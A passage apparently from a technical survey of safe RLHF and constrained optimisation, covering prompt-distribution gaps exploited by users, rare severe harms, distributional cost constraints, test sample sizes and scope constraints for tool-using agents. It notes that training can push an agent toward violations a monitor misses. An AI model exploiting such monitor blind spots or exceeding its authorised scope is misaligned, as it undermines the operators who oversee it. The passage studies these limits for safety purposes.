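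The constraint averages over a fixed distribution of prompts, which becomes a problem after training. Suppose the model always responds harmfully to 1% of the training prompts and never to the rest. It meets a 1% limit, but a user who knows one of those prompts gets a harmful response every time. Dai and colleagues added prompts from successful attacks to their training data, so the distribution changed between rounds. Their method covers only single responses, and they leave longer conversations for future work.

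### Rare and severe harm

An expected cost can in principle account for severity, if a catastrophic response has a much higher cost than a rude one. But comparisons are a poor way to learn such large costs. In the standard model of human choices, a person judges response A to be more harmful than B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the difference in cost. This probability is 99.995% for D = 10 and even closer to 100% for D = 20, so telling these two differences apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons. The bound of Du and colleagues reflects this problem with a factor of about exp(C), where C is the largest possible cost. For C = 10, this factor is about 22,000.

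*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs by requiring that, for every level z, the trained model's cost exceed z no more often than a reference policy's does. In tests on prompts unlike the training data, versions that gave extra weight to the highest costs won more harmlessness comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost.

For single responses, this stricter requirement still fits the theory of convex constraints. The probability that the cost exceeds z is linear in π because it is the sum of the probabilities of all responses with a cost above z. The requirement is therefore a large set of linear constraints, one for each z. No policy can meet all of them with a margin, because the policy and the reference policy both have zero probability of exceeding the highest possible cost. A designer can restore the margin by checking only a finite number of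 cost levels, each of which the reference policy sometimes exceeds. However, the training method replaces the exact requirement with an approximation that gradient methods can handle, and the costs still come from a learned model.

Rare harm is also hard to detect by testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses are catastrophic, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test responses, none of them catastrophic. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test.

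### Agents that use tools

A language model that can run programs, send messages or change files takes many actions in one episode, and some of them have lasting effects. The theorems above for language models treat a response as a single step, so they don't cover such an agent. The earlier theorems for constrained MDPs allow many steps, but so far they apply to an agent with tools only by analogy.

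An operator who wants the agent to stay within its authorised scope first has to express this as a cost, for example 1 for every action outside the scope and 0 for every other action. If a program can check the rule, such as a list of permitted files, the surrounding software can block forbidden actions, and the operator doesn't need a guarantee about training. The constraint is useful for cases that need judgement, such as whether the agent may send a customer's details to a contractor. In those cases, the cost has to come from people or a learned model and can be wrong. If a monitor misses some violations, training can shift the agent towards them, just as it favoured the unrecognised wording.

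The state would also have to contain everything that affects authorisation. Sending an email may be acceptable until the agent has read a confidential file, and an operator may withdraw permission halfway through a task. Including the full history of instructions and actions solves this in principle, but creates exponentially many states.

The limit has to be above zero to leave any margin. A limit of 0.001 violations per task leaves a margin of at most 0.001 and allows 1,000 violations in a million tasks. An agent that never uses its tools could serve as the known safe policy, but the bounds on the initial wait grow like 1/δ₀², so they would contain a factor of a million. Stopping partway through a task may not be safe, because an interrupted change to a database may do more harm than a completed one.

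Finally, the episodes would have to be repeatable. A developer can restore a simulated computer to its starting state after each task, but the guarantee then carries over to real systems only if they respond with the same probabilities. On real systems, the agent can't take back a message or a leaked password, and the people it deals with remember what it did. The theorems for a single long run don't help either, since they assume the agent can return to states it has left.
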